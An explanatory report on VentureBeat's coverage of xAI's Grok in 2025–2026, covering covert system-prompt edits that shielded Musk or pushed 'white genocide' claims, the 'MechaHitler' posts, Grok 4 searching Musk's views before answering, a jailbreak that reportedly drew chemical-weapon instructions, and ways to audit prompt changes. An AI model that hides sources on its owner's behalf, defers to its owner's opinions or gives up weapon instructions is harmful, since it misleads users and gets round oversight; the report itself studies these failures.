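# Carl Franzen's VentureBeat coverage of Grok controversies and xAI's safety practices

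## What did Carl Franzen cover, and for whom?

Carl Franzen is executive editor of VentureBeat, an online trade publication about business technology, and he reports on new AI models. In 2025 and 2026 he wrote repeatedly about Grok, the chatbot and family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's models scored well in tests, and several cost little to use. Over the same period, the Grok account on Musk's social network, X, posted antisemitic remarks, flattered Musk and produced sexualised images of real people. Franzen covered both the products and the failures, often in the same article, and usually finished with advice to companies considering building on Grok.

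Gage (2026), in *Recipe Card*, profiled Franzen alongside VentureBeat's editorial director, Michael Nuñez, and noted that the two cover the same topics. Nuñez wrote one of VentureBeat's articles on Grok's antisemitic answers.

### The readers

VentureBeat began as a publication about start-ups. Matt Marshall, who had covered venture capital for the San Jose Mercury News, launched it in September 2006, according to his staff profile, VentureBeat's *Matt Marshall*. Its newsletter is now aimed at "enterprise AI, data, and security leaders", according to the sign-up notice above VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* (2025). "Enterprise" here means large organisations as customers, so the typical reader runs a technology or security department, or has to approve its purchases.

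The articles openly address that person. In February 2025 VentureBeat closed a report on Grok 3 with a passage for "CTOs [chief technology officers] and business executives" comparing suppliers. In September it recommended a newer model to "technical decision makers". Nuñez wrote for the same people when he told VentureBeat's readers in July 2025 to vet AI systems for bias, safety and reliability before adopting them. The buyer's point of view seems to come from the publication at least as much as from Franzen.

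An insurer that wants software to summarise claims can rent a model from xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or a dozen others. It will compare them on price, speed and accuracy, and on how likely each is to embarrass it in front of customers. If Grok looks risky, the insurer loses little by choosing another model. Franzen therefore keeps returning to whether a company should use Grok, and the answer can change with each release. The danger that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale is a separate question. That worry applies to every supplier on the insurer's list, so choosing one over another does not settle it.

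The coverage focused on buyers' interests even when the hazard was more serious. The February 2025 article relayed a user's allegation that Grok 3 had given him detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. VentureBeat concluded that customers might hesitate, "fearing their own liability or risks from its outputs". It added that a permissive model could suit some businesses, such as those in entertainment or sexual health. A safety researcher would have first asked whether the instructions worked and how much they helped someone who could not otherwise have made the weapon.

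This approach produces concrete advice that readers can check against a particular model on a particular date. Its weakness is that it tends to give less attention to people who are not customers. When users had Grok undress women in photographs, VentureBeat reported the outcry from victims' advocates and officials, but its analysis focused on how the scandal would affect the brand of a company that adopted Grok.

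### Grok on X and Grok for developers

According to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*, Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it acquired X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. For simplicity, this report uses the name xAI throughout.

xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) explained that late in 2024 Grok became a kind of public assistant on X, where any user can tag @grok in a post and the Grok account answers in the thread. Other users see the reply, and screenshots of a bad one can spread within minutes. Most of the failures in the coverage happened in this setting, including the one covered in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, from May 2025.

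Businesses mostly use Grok through an application programming interface (API) rather than a chatbot page. An API lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive its output, so a company's customers might never learn that Grok was involved. The developer pays by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. VentureBeat reported that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens the model returned. At those rates, a company would have paid $750 for 100,000 conversations if its assistant read 1,000 tokens and wrote 300 in each.

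xAI has added other ways to buy. Grok Business, which it launched around the turn of 2026 at $30 a month per user, is a ready-made assistant for a company's own staff. Large cloud providers resell the models too: AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommended that model for customer support, case-law research and questions about financial documents. A business that already rents its computing from Amazon can therefore try Grok without opening an account with xAI.

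xAI does not always release the public and commercial versions of Grok together. It put Grok 4.1 on X and in its apps on 17 November 2025, and VentureBeat at first warned developers that they could not build on it. Two days later, xAI made a variant named Grok 4.1 Fast available through its API.

It is less clear how much the bot on X has in common with the models xAI sells. In November 2025, VentureBeat (2025) reported that they shared a lineage but might have different safeguards, and noted that xAI had not explained how much they differed. By January, VentureBeat was writing that the bot on X "appears to be a totally separate product". The difference matters to buyers because a failure caused by instructions xAI gave only to the bot should not affect a company using the API, while a failure that comes from training may well appear in the company's own software.

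### System prompts

These instructions are mostly in the system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation to steer the model without retraining it.

Suppose a chain of paint shops runs a chatbot on a rented model with the system prompt "You help customers of a paint shop. Keep answers short." When a customer asks what to put on a damp bathroom wall, the chatbot compares three brands. Then a manager adds the line "In every answer, present Northgate as the most reliable brand." The chatbot now recommends Northgate for the bathroom wall and for garden fences, and it tells a customer whose Northgate paint has peeled that the brand is very reliable and the wall was probably at fault. Nobody has retrained the model, and if the manager deletes the line, the old answers come back.

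This works because a language model produces its answer by continuing a text, token by token, and the operator's software puts the system prompt at the top of that text every time. The manager's edit changes only the text and leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, unchanged.

An instruction to leave something out works the same way but is harder to catch. If the manager had written "Ignore reports of faults in Northgate paint", each answer would have looked normal, and only a customer who already knew about the reports could have noticed that they were missing.

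Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* observed that editing a system prompt is far simpler than changing the model itself, as Anthropic did when it made a version of its model Claude that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into all sorts of conversations. Anthropic had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them. The ease of editing a system prompt also creates an oversight problem, because one person can alter a public product in a few minutes. The researcher Renée DiResta wrote that every major model has a system prompt, and argued that any stance a company hardcodes there should be public, with a record of versions.

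xAI placed a fixed text before any system prompt that an API customer wrote for Grok 4 Fast. Customers could add to this text but could not replace it. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, describes the text as a reminder of xAI's safety policy and also mentions filters on incoming requests.

### Model cards and benchmarks

One kind of evidence a buyer can use to judge a model is its model card, a document in which the developer describes how it trained and tested the model, including the safety tests. The card for Grok 4 Fast covered resistance to misuse, deception, political bias and knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It also disclosed the fixed opening text, which an outsider could not easily have confirmed. The company selling the model writes the card and chooses most of the tests, which limits its value as evidence. Even so, a buyer has less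 to check without a card, and xAI had not published one for Grok 4 when VentureBeat covered the launch.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of very hard science questions, and Grok 4 answered 88% of them correctly. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, runs several benchmarks and combines the results into a single Intelligence Index. It ran its tests independently of xAI, but used a copy of Grok 4 that xAI had supplied before the public release.

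By September 2025 the leading models had such similar scores near the top of GPQA Diamond that VentureBeat doubted the benchmark could still separate them, and suggested that companies write tests from their own work. A benchmark score also covers only what is in the test. A set of science questions would not show that a chatbot was going to bring up South African politics in an unrelated conversation, so a model could lead the rankings in the same week that its public account caused a scandal.

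### The articles

| Date | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok 3's system prompt | Probably Franzen |
| May 2025 | The bot's remarks on South Africa | Probably Franzen |
| June 2025 | Opinion article on Musk's plans for Grok | Franzen |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic answers | Michael Nuñez |
| 10 July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | Franzen |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | Probably Franzen |
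| 18 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | Probably Franzen |
| 20 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast and praise of Musk | Franzen |
| January 2026 | Grok Business and Enterprise | Probably Franzen |
| About May 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Probably Franzen |

The evidence for authorship varies. A syndicated notice of the 20 November article, *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* (Franzen, 2025), carries his byline. The June and July articles have the same author, since the July piece on Grok 4 repeats the June advice as "my prior recommendation" and refers to Nuñez as a colleague. The June article's illustration suggests that this author is Franzen. Its file name begins with "cfr0z3n", and the file name of the illustration on Nuñez's article begins with "nuneybits". These look like the two men's user names on an image generator.

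Only the beat and the familiar advice to buyers link the other articles to Franzen, and Nuñez writes about the same things. It seems safest to treat those articles as VentureBeat's position and be a little careful about calling them Franzen's. In the three articles most firmly attributed to him, Franzen told businesses to avoid Grok in June and July 2025 and to test it rigorously in November, so the main change in his advice does not depend on the less certain articles.

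xAI has kept releasing models since Grok 4.3. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 in July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) followed in August, and in September Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, covered the next one. According to Axios, the company was pitching Grok 4.5 less as a consumer chatbot than as a tool for coding and for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence.

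## What did the reporting show about changes to Grok's system prompt?

VentureBeat covered two cases in the first half of 2025 in which someone changed the instructions on a political subject in Grok's system prompt. Users noticed each change within hours or days, and xAI disowned it.

### The February 2025 edit

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Some of its early answers embarrassed him. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that Grok 3 called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation and put Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added a line to the system prompt to keep Grok from commenting on death-penalty cases.

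Around 23 February, an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of a different line: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok 3 could search the web before answering, and a search might still turn up such sources, but Grok was supposed to disregard them.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and engineering lead, confirmed the edit. The screenshots alone would have been weak evidence, since a chatbot can invent text when asked for its instructions. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quoted his explanation that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point". In a separate post, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and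 had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

VentureBeat quoted the remark about culture but mentioned neither the reversal nor the denial, so its readers could have thought the filter was still in place. It also reported a useful question from Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, who asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Either answer would have reflected badly on xAI, because either a recent recruit could decide without approval what Grok told the public about its owner, or a reviewer had missed a conspicuous line. The Decoder reported that the change had slipped through a review before a larger update.

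Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. His argument has some merit, although the prompt also included an instruction that Grok never display it. He described that instruction as a precaution against the text accidentally appearing in answers.

### The chemical-weapon allegation

VentureBeat centered its article on the contrast between Grok 3's specific instruction protecting Musk and Trump from criticism and the few limits it seemed to have on dangerous subjects. For the second point, it relied on Linus Ekenstam, the cofounder of a marketing software company, who alleged on X that Grok had given him "hundreds of pages" of instructions for making chemical weapons.

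The article's evidence for this was Ekenstam's own posts. VentureBeat reported no test of its own and quoted no chemist on whether the instructions would have worked. The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* collected similar complaints from other users about weapons and illegal drugs, which makes it more likely that Grok 3 refused too little. At least one of those users had relied on a jailbreak, a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards seem to have been weak, but the posts give little idea of how much practical help Grok would have been to someone trying to build a weapon.

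Ekenstam later wrote that xAI had added guardrails that seemed to catch the initial requests, though he could still get around some of them. VentureBeat had no other source for the fix. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) set out measures to keep the company's models from being used for weapons of mass destruction, and acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make such weapons easier to develop.

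The contrast probably proves less about xAI's priorities than the article implied. A prompt edit is quick, whereas getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably takes training and testing. Outsiders could not have told whether xAI cared more about its owner's reputation than about chemical weapons, or whether one employee had edited the prompt and xAI had done little safety work on a model it built very quickly. A business considering Grok 3 would have been getting the same model in either case.

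VentureBeat gave technology executives fairly mild advice, without telling anyone to avoid Grok. It suggested that Grok 3 might not suit organisations that wanted politically neutral AI, and pointed to rival models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It also urged executives to look at a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its provider and users want, before building on it.

### South Africa, May 2025

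On Wednesday 14 May 2025, the Grok bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about other things. One user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph about attacks on farms and "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, gave this example and another in which a user asked for a papal message in terms of the video game Fortnite. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users* included a question about the cost of switching business software, which was closer to its readers' work.

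According to the conspiracy theory, there is a plot to exterminate white South Africans, particularly farmers. Nolan and Smith called the allegations unfounded, citing police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the claim, and the Trump administration had resettled 59 white South Africans as refugees that same week.

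Many of Grok's replies disputed the claim even as they brought it up. Grok also told users that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. VentureBeat reported this on the first day, warning that chatbots often make things up and that Grok's account needed support from other records. That warning was sensible. CNBC got similar explanations from Grok through several accounts, according to a report carried by CNBC Africa, but on Thursday morning Grok denied that anyone had programmed it that way. A model has no record of who edited its prompt and can at best repeat or paraphrase the text it is given, so Grok's earlier answer may have roughly described a real instruction but could not have identified who wrote it.

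xAI gave its explanation on Thursday evening. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated company policy and had bypassed the existing review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software code that keeps a record of revisions. It would also add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

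*Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out that xAI did not name the person responsible, say exactly what they had changed, or explain how the edit had got past review. The company also did not say whether the problem affected the API, a question VentureBeat had raised on the first day. xAI's statement mentioned only the bot on X, so customers building on the API may well have been unaffected.

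VentureBeat concluded that businesses should not treat AI models as interchangeable. A company that picks a model also gets its quirks, which will show up in what its employees and customers read. VentureBeat did not go as far as advising businesses to avoid Grok.

xAI more or less answered De Kraker's question in May when it promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The need for these checks implies that employees had been able to make such edits until then, regardless of the rules.

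### Who ordered the changes?

xAI admitted that both edits happened and that its review was weak, which is good evidence for those claims. There is very little evidence about who ordered the edits.

People had obvious reasons to suspect Musk. The February line protected his reputation, and the May instruction concerned a subject he had been posting about. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* cited a report that in 2023 he had demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm after a post by President Biden drew more views than his own. Gizmodo openly speculated that something similar had happened with Grok. The 2023 report makes it more plausible that Musk would intervene in a product for personal reasons, but it does not show that he was involved in either edit.

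Babuschkin's denial counts for something on the other side because it was specific and public, but he worked for Musk and no outsider could check it. It also covered only the February incident, so it can't be applied to the one in May. xAI's May statement did not mention Musk, and that omission shouldn't be read as an admission.

A Rolling Stone journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk, and Grok replied that the boss would not need to sneak around. The reply is worthless as testimony and not very strong as an argument, since an owner who can overrule the review process can also ignore it.

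For a business customer, who changed the prompt would matter mainly because it affects whether xAI's remedy, mandatory review, could work. Review should stop a careless or disgruntled employee, but it would protect much less against the owner, because the reviewers ultimately answer to him.

### What can outsiders learn from published prompts?

Because xAI published the prompts on GitHub, outsiders could see what it had asked Grok to do and when the wording changed, and could rerun old versions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* described how Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the prompts xAI had published at different points. The Times found, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right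 on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. The version for businesses, without those prompts, gave more neutral answers. This is the best evidence that much of the public bot's slant came from its instructions.

The method works only if the published prompt is the one in use. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that in July 2025 xAI blamed another failure on wording that did not appear in its published history. He thought xAI was updating the files by hand and urged it to automate the process. Still, xAI was more open than most of its competitors. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed published prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X, and none for the leading models from OpenAI, Google or Meta. But in April 2026 Willison wrote in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*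 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped publishing its prompts by then or Willison did not count it.

There is a way to look for changes without relying on the company. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that compares a model's answers to the same questions on two dates:

1. Ask each question several times on both dates, and convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
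2. Average the numbers for each date and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two dates at random, many times over, and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as dissimilar as the real ones.
4. If this happens less than 5% of the time, treat the difference as a real change.

In 50 comparisons based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 in which the researchers had altered the prompt and none of the 13 in which they had left it alone. However, an auditor would need to have collected answers before the change, and a positive result would not show what the company had done or why.

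Grok's answers can change because of a new prompt or new training, and published prompts cannot show training. In April 2025, Grok 2 and Grok 3 stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), which suspected additional training or some other hidden control. When someone called for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Similarly, DiResta had asked in May for companies to disclose when they had manually adjusted a model in response to the news or an executive's decision. She worried that publishing prompts could be "transparency theater".

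Later research suggests that she was right to ask for more. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina had Grok rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, scores from Grok 4's web version ranged from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November they had settled at around 71, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Musk had reposted a message about a prompt update on 7 November, but the researchers found no official documentation of one. The first two rounds were small and exploratory, but a shift this large is hard to attribute to chance.

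Their results also complicate the idea that businesses get the more neutral Grok. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast rated the same claim 75 on average through the API. On the web, it gave a bare zero in 13 of 15 attempts, which the researchers considered more a malfunction than a judgement. A buyer who had tried the public chatbot would have learned almost nothing about how the API version handled the question.

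Differences between releases can be just as hard to see. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran scripted conversations in which the user revealed a political identity and then asked about abortion. Answers were scored from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with users on either side, and its answers to strong liberals averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals answers near the middle of the scale but still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.83 for the strongest conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would have missed most of the change. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended it. Grok 3 was no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations.

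## Why did Franzen tell businesses to avoid Grok in mid-2025?

In a June 2025 opinion article for VentureBeat, Franzen told companies not to build on Grok because Musk had announced that he would change what it treated as fact. Franzen repeated the argument in July, when xAI launched Grok 4 a day after its bot on X praised Hitler.

### The June argument

Musk had been disputing Grok's answers. On 14 June he posted that the far left was "murderously violent", and Grok contradicted him. He called one of its corrections a "major fail" and accused it of "parroting legacy media". A week later he announced that xAI would use the next Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reported that he also asked X users for "divisive facts". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025)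 found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

Franzen argued that a company building on Grok needs accurate facts from it, and Musk had said openly that he would "fix" the ones he disputed. Customers couldn't predict which facts those would be, because that depended on what Musk came to believe or want. Sharing his politics offered little protection, since he might later promote a false claim that damaged the customer's trade. Because plenty of other models were available, Franzen concluded that Grok was "sadly best avoided".

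He gave two examples. In one, the owner of a bicycle-tour company in Cape Town finds Grok telling tourists that the city is dangerous, based on poor sources that suit a political view. In the other, a stockbroker builds an assistant on Grok to summarise market news, and it plays down reports of trouble at Tesla or SpaceX. The second example is stronger because omissions are hard to notice and Musk has money at stake.

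Both examples were hypothetical. The closest real precedent was February's filter on criticism of Musk and Trump, which was meant to hide sources in much the same way. But that filter was a prompt edit to a consumer product, while Musk was now proposing to retrain the model, which could also affect companies using the API. The June plan therefore gave businesses more reason to worry than either of the earlier incidents.

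Franzen also compared Musk's plan with Google's early image generator in Gemini, which drew America's founders as people of various races. Silicon Valley investors such as Marc Andreessen mocked it, and Google changed it. Franzen asked why the same people were not objecting to Musk. This is a fair point about consistency, but the motives may have differed. Axios, which made the same comparison that week, thought Google was trying to correct for a lack of diversity in its training images.

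Franzen told readers that he was a left-leaning Kamala Harris voter and that Musk's stance disgusted him. The disclosure helps readers judge his tone, but his advice doesn't depend on his politics, since a conservative broker would also want to hear about problems at Tesla. He hurt his case more by misquoting Musk. Musk had written of "adding missing information", which Franzen quoted correctly once but later changed to "adding misinformation", making Musk appear to admit that he planned to add falsehoods. Franzen's argument holds even with the correct quotation, because Musk would still have decided what was missing.

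Grok kept correcting Musk, which counted against Franzen's argument. Franzen gave it credit for this and asked how long it would last. The New York Times tests of Grok's prompts gave part of the answer in September. The Decoder reported that xAI had sometimes moved the public bot to the right directly in response to Musk's complaints, although many answers on social issues such as abortion moved left, according to the passage FlowingData quoted. In *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Francis quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and still criticised Musk every day. This suggests reassuring limits on Musk's power over the model, but customers also have to live with the side effects of failed attempts to change it.

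A harder objection is that any model's owner can slant its answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that other companies were already discussing how to adjust answers for users and regulators, and that Musk was merely saying "the quiet part out loud". Companies can slant answers by choosing the training data, by rewarding preferred answers after the main training, or by using one model's output to train a smaller, slanted one. Franzen didn't really address the risk that a buyer who leaves Grok to avoid Musk's stated plan could end up with a competitor that slants its model without saying so.

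### From 4 to 12 July

Within two weeks of the article, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" on X, a much worse problem than a political slant. The dates below come mainly from NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

- 4 July: Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".
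- 5–6 July: Grok gave antisemitic answers about Hollywood. xAI added prompt lines telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.
- 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time: xAI made the code change that it later blamed.
- 8 July: Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted many of the posts, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and stopped the bot's text replies.
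- 9 July: Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, resigned without giving a reason. Musk launched Grok 4 that evening.
- 11–12 July: xAI apologised, late on Friday night in the United States.

Nuñez covered the weekend's answers for VentureBeat. In June, Grok had told users that claims of Jewish control of Hollywood were tied to antisemitic myths. That weekend, it answered that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership in major studios" and that critics linked this to progressive content. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, shows the longer exchange, in which a user prompted this answer by asking whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood, but Grok named the group. Asked about Musk's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok replied in the first person, as if it were Musk. Nuñez pointed to a published instruction for Grok to "emulate" Musk's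 public statements and style, which might explain the first-person reply.

Grok's posts of 8 July began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had celebrated children's deaths in the Texas floods. Grok gave that name to a woman in a screenshot who was apparently unconnected to the account. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot. Grok then used a phrase from an antisemitic meme to comment on the Jewish surname. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in another reply it described camps. Other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

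In his Grok 4 article, Franzen credited Nuñez with reporting both the Hitler remarks and the Hollywood answers. The published text of Nuñez's article includes only the Hollywood answers, and it covers a weekend that ended two days before the Hitler posts. VentureBeat may have changed the article, or Franzen may have conflated two stories. NPR and Czopek both quoted the Hitler remarks, so the remarks are not in doubt.

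### What caused the posts?

Suspicion first fell on the lines that xAI had added over the weekend. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, guessed that the instructions about media bias and politically incorrect claims were the root of the problem. These instructions had already coincided with a milder change in Grok's answers. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

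xAI blamed different lines. By its account, the late-night code change brought back old instructions that it had retired, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops, and traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

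The last two would have made Grok copy the tone of the posts around it. Grok reads a thread before it replies, so in a thread full of extremist jokes it had to match an extremist tone. Its reply then became part of the thread, and the next user could push it a little further. This explanation fits the posts in which neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, but it fits less well with Engadget's report that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting.

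xAI's explanation also starts too late to cover the weekend. The code change came on Monday night, after the Hollywood answers, which Swindle, in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, placed on 5–6 July. Those answers need another cause, perhaps the weekend's prompt edits or whatever else Musk's "improvement" involved.

Some observers doubted that a prompt alone could have done this. The programmer Ian Bicking, whose comment Willison quoted, argued that a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety in general. thezvi agreed and suspected fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples. However, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Both views could be right if xAI's training had left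 the model with weak resistance, which the instructions then exposed.

For API customers, training is the more worrying explanation. thezvi noted that, by all reports so far, the private version of Grok had behaved normally. He also warned that users had selected the worst screenshots and that posts could carry invisible instructions to the bot. Although the scandal was strong evidence that xAI made careless changes, it was fairly weak evidence that a company's own Grok application would start praising Hitler.

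### The Grok 4 launch article

Franzen's VentureBeat report on the Grok 4 launch opened with a "seemingly unrepentant and unbothered" Musk presenting "the smartest AI in the world". Musk talked about truth-seeking and the values one should instil in a powerful child, but neither he nor his team mentioned the antisemitic posts. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) confirmed this, but added that Musk had addressed the posts earlier that day, which Franzen left out. Franzen was right that Musk had not apologised, and xAI apologised only after his article was published. Musk did speak about danger in general terms. *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Béchard, 2025) quoted him as saying that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

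The best argument in the article came from Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. He counted three incidents in which "apparently unvetted changes" to Grok 3 had caused a large ethical problem and an emergency rollback, and thought xAI should have addressed this honestly at the launch. He added that there were many very good models and that developers want to trust the one they build on. His argument holds regardless of anyone's opinion of Musk, because a company whose software relies on Grok needs xAI to test changes of any kind before releasing them.

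Franzen still based his conclusion on Musk's intentions, writing that Musk's wish to make Grok reflect his beliefs made it a poor source for businesses. He repeated the June advice word for word. Willison made a similar argument to Mollick's, telling the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises" (Willison, 2025, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*).

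Franzen set this advice beside test results that gave buyers a reason to ignore it. All of them are now historical.

| Test | What it covers | Score reported for Grok 4 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 73 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 88% | Artificial Analysis |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 15.9% | ARC Prize |
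| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | PhD-level questions in many subjects | 24% | Probably Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | PhD-level questions in many subjects | 44% | xAI, for Grok 4 Heavy |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70 on the index. On ARC-AGI-2, the next-best commercial model, Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6%.

Franzen's two scores for Humanity's Last Exam came from different models. He presented 24% and 44% as one model's scores without and with tools such as web search, but the 44% was for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on a problem and compares their findings, according to The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* (2025). xAI's own figures for the ordinary Grok 4 were 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported. Tools therefore added about 13 percentage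 points to Grok 4's score, not the 20 implied by Franzen's figures. This doesn't change the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 26.9% with tools.

The mix-up could still have misled a buyer. Franzen listed Grok 4 Heavy as available through the API, but according to Willison's collected posts (2026), it was then available only with a $300-a-month subscription. A developer who paid for API access to get the model that scored 44% would have received the other model.

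Grok 4 was also more expensive than its rivals. At the prices in Franzen's article, the 100,000 conversations would have cost $750 on Grok 4, $440 on o3 and $425 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 also produced text more than twice as fast. For ordinary office work, a company that followed his advice gave up three points on Artificial Analysis' index and saved about 40%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes an index of nine newer tests, so Grok 4's score of 73 cannot be compared with current scores.

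### Searching for Musk's opinion

Franzen noted that users of Grok 4 were already reporting antisemitic remarks from the consumer app. Over the next few days other people found stranger behaviour. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Another user saw it look for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

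Willison found no instruction in the system prompt for Grok to consult Musk's views. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison. He guessed that when Grok was asked for its own opinion, it reasoned that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so it searched for his views. xAI gave essentially the same explanation on 15 July. Franzen had worried that Musk would deliberately impose his views, but in this case Grok apparently deferred to Musk without being instructed to.

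xAI also dealt with a problem that the scandal itself had created. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes and replied "Hitler". The company added instructions that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and that Grok should not search for information about its own identity.

### The missing model card

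Franzen reported on 10 July that xAI had released no model card for Grok 4, and Willison noticed the same thing that day. Franzen was concerned that outsiders could not easily check the company's claims about performance. Researchers at competing laboratories raised questions about dangerous capabilities because the card was missing.

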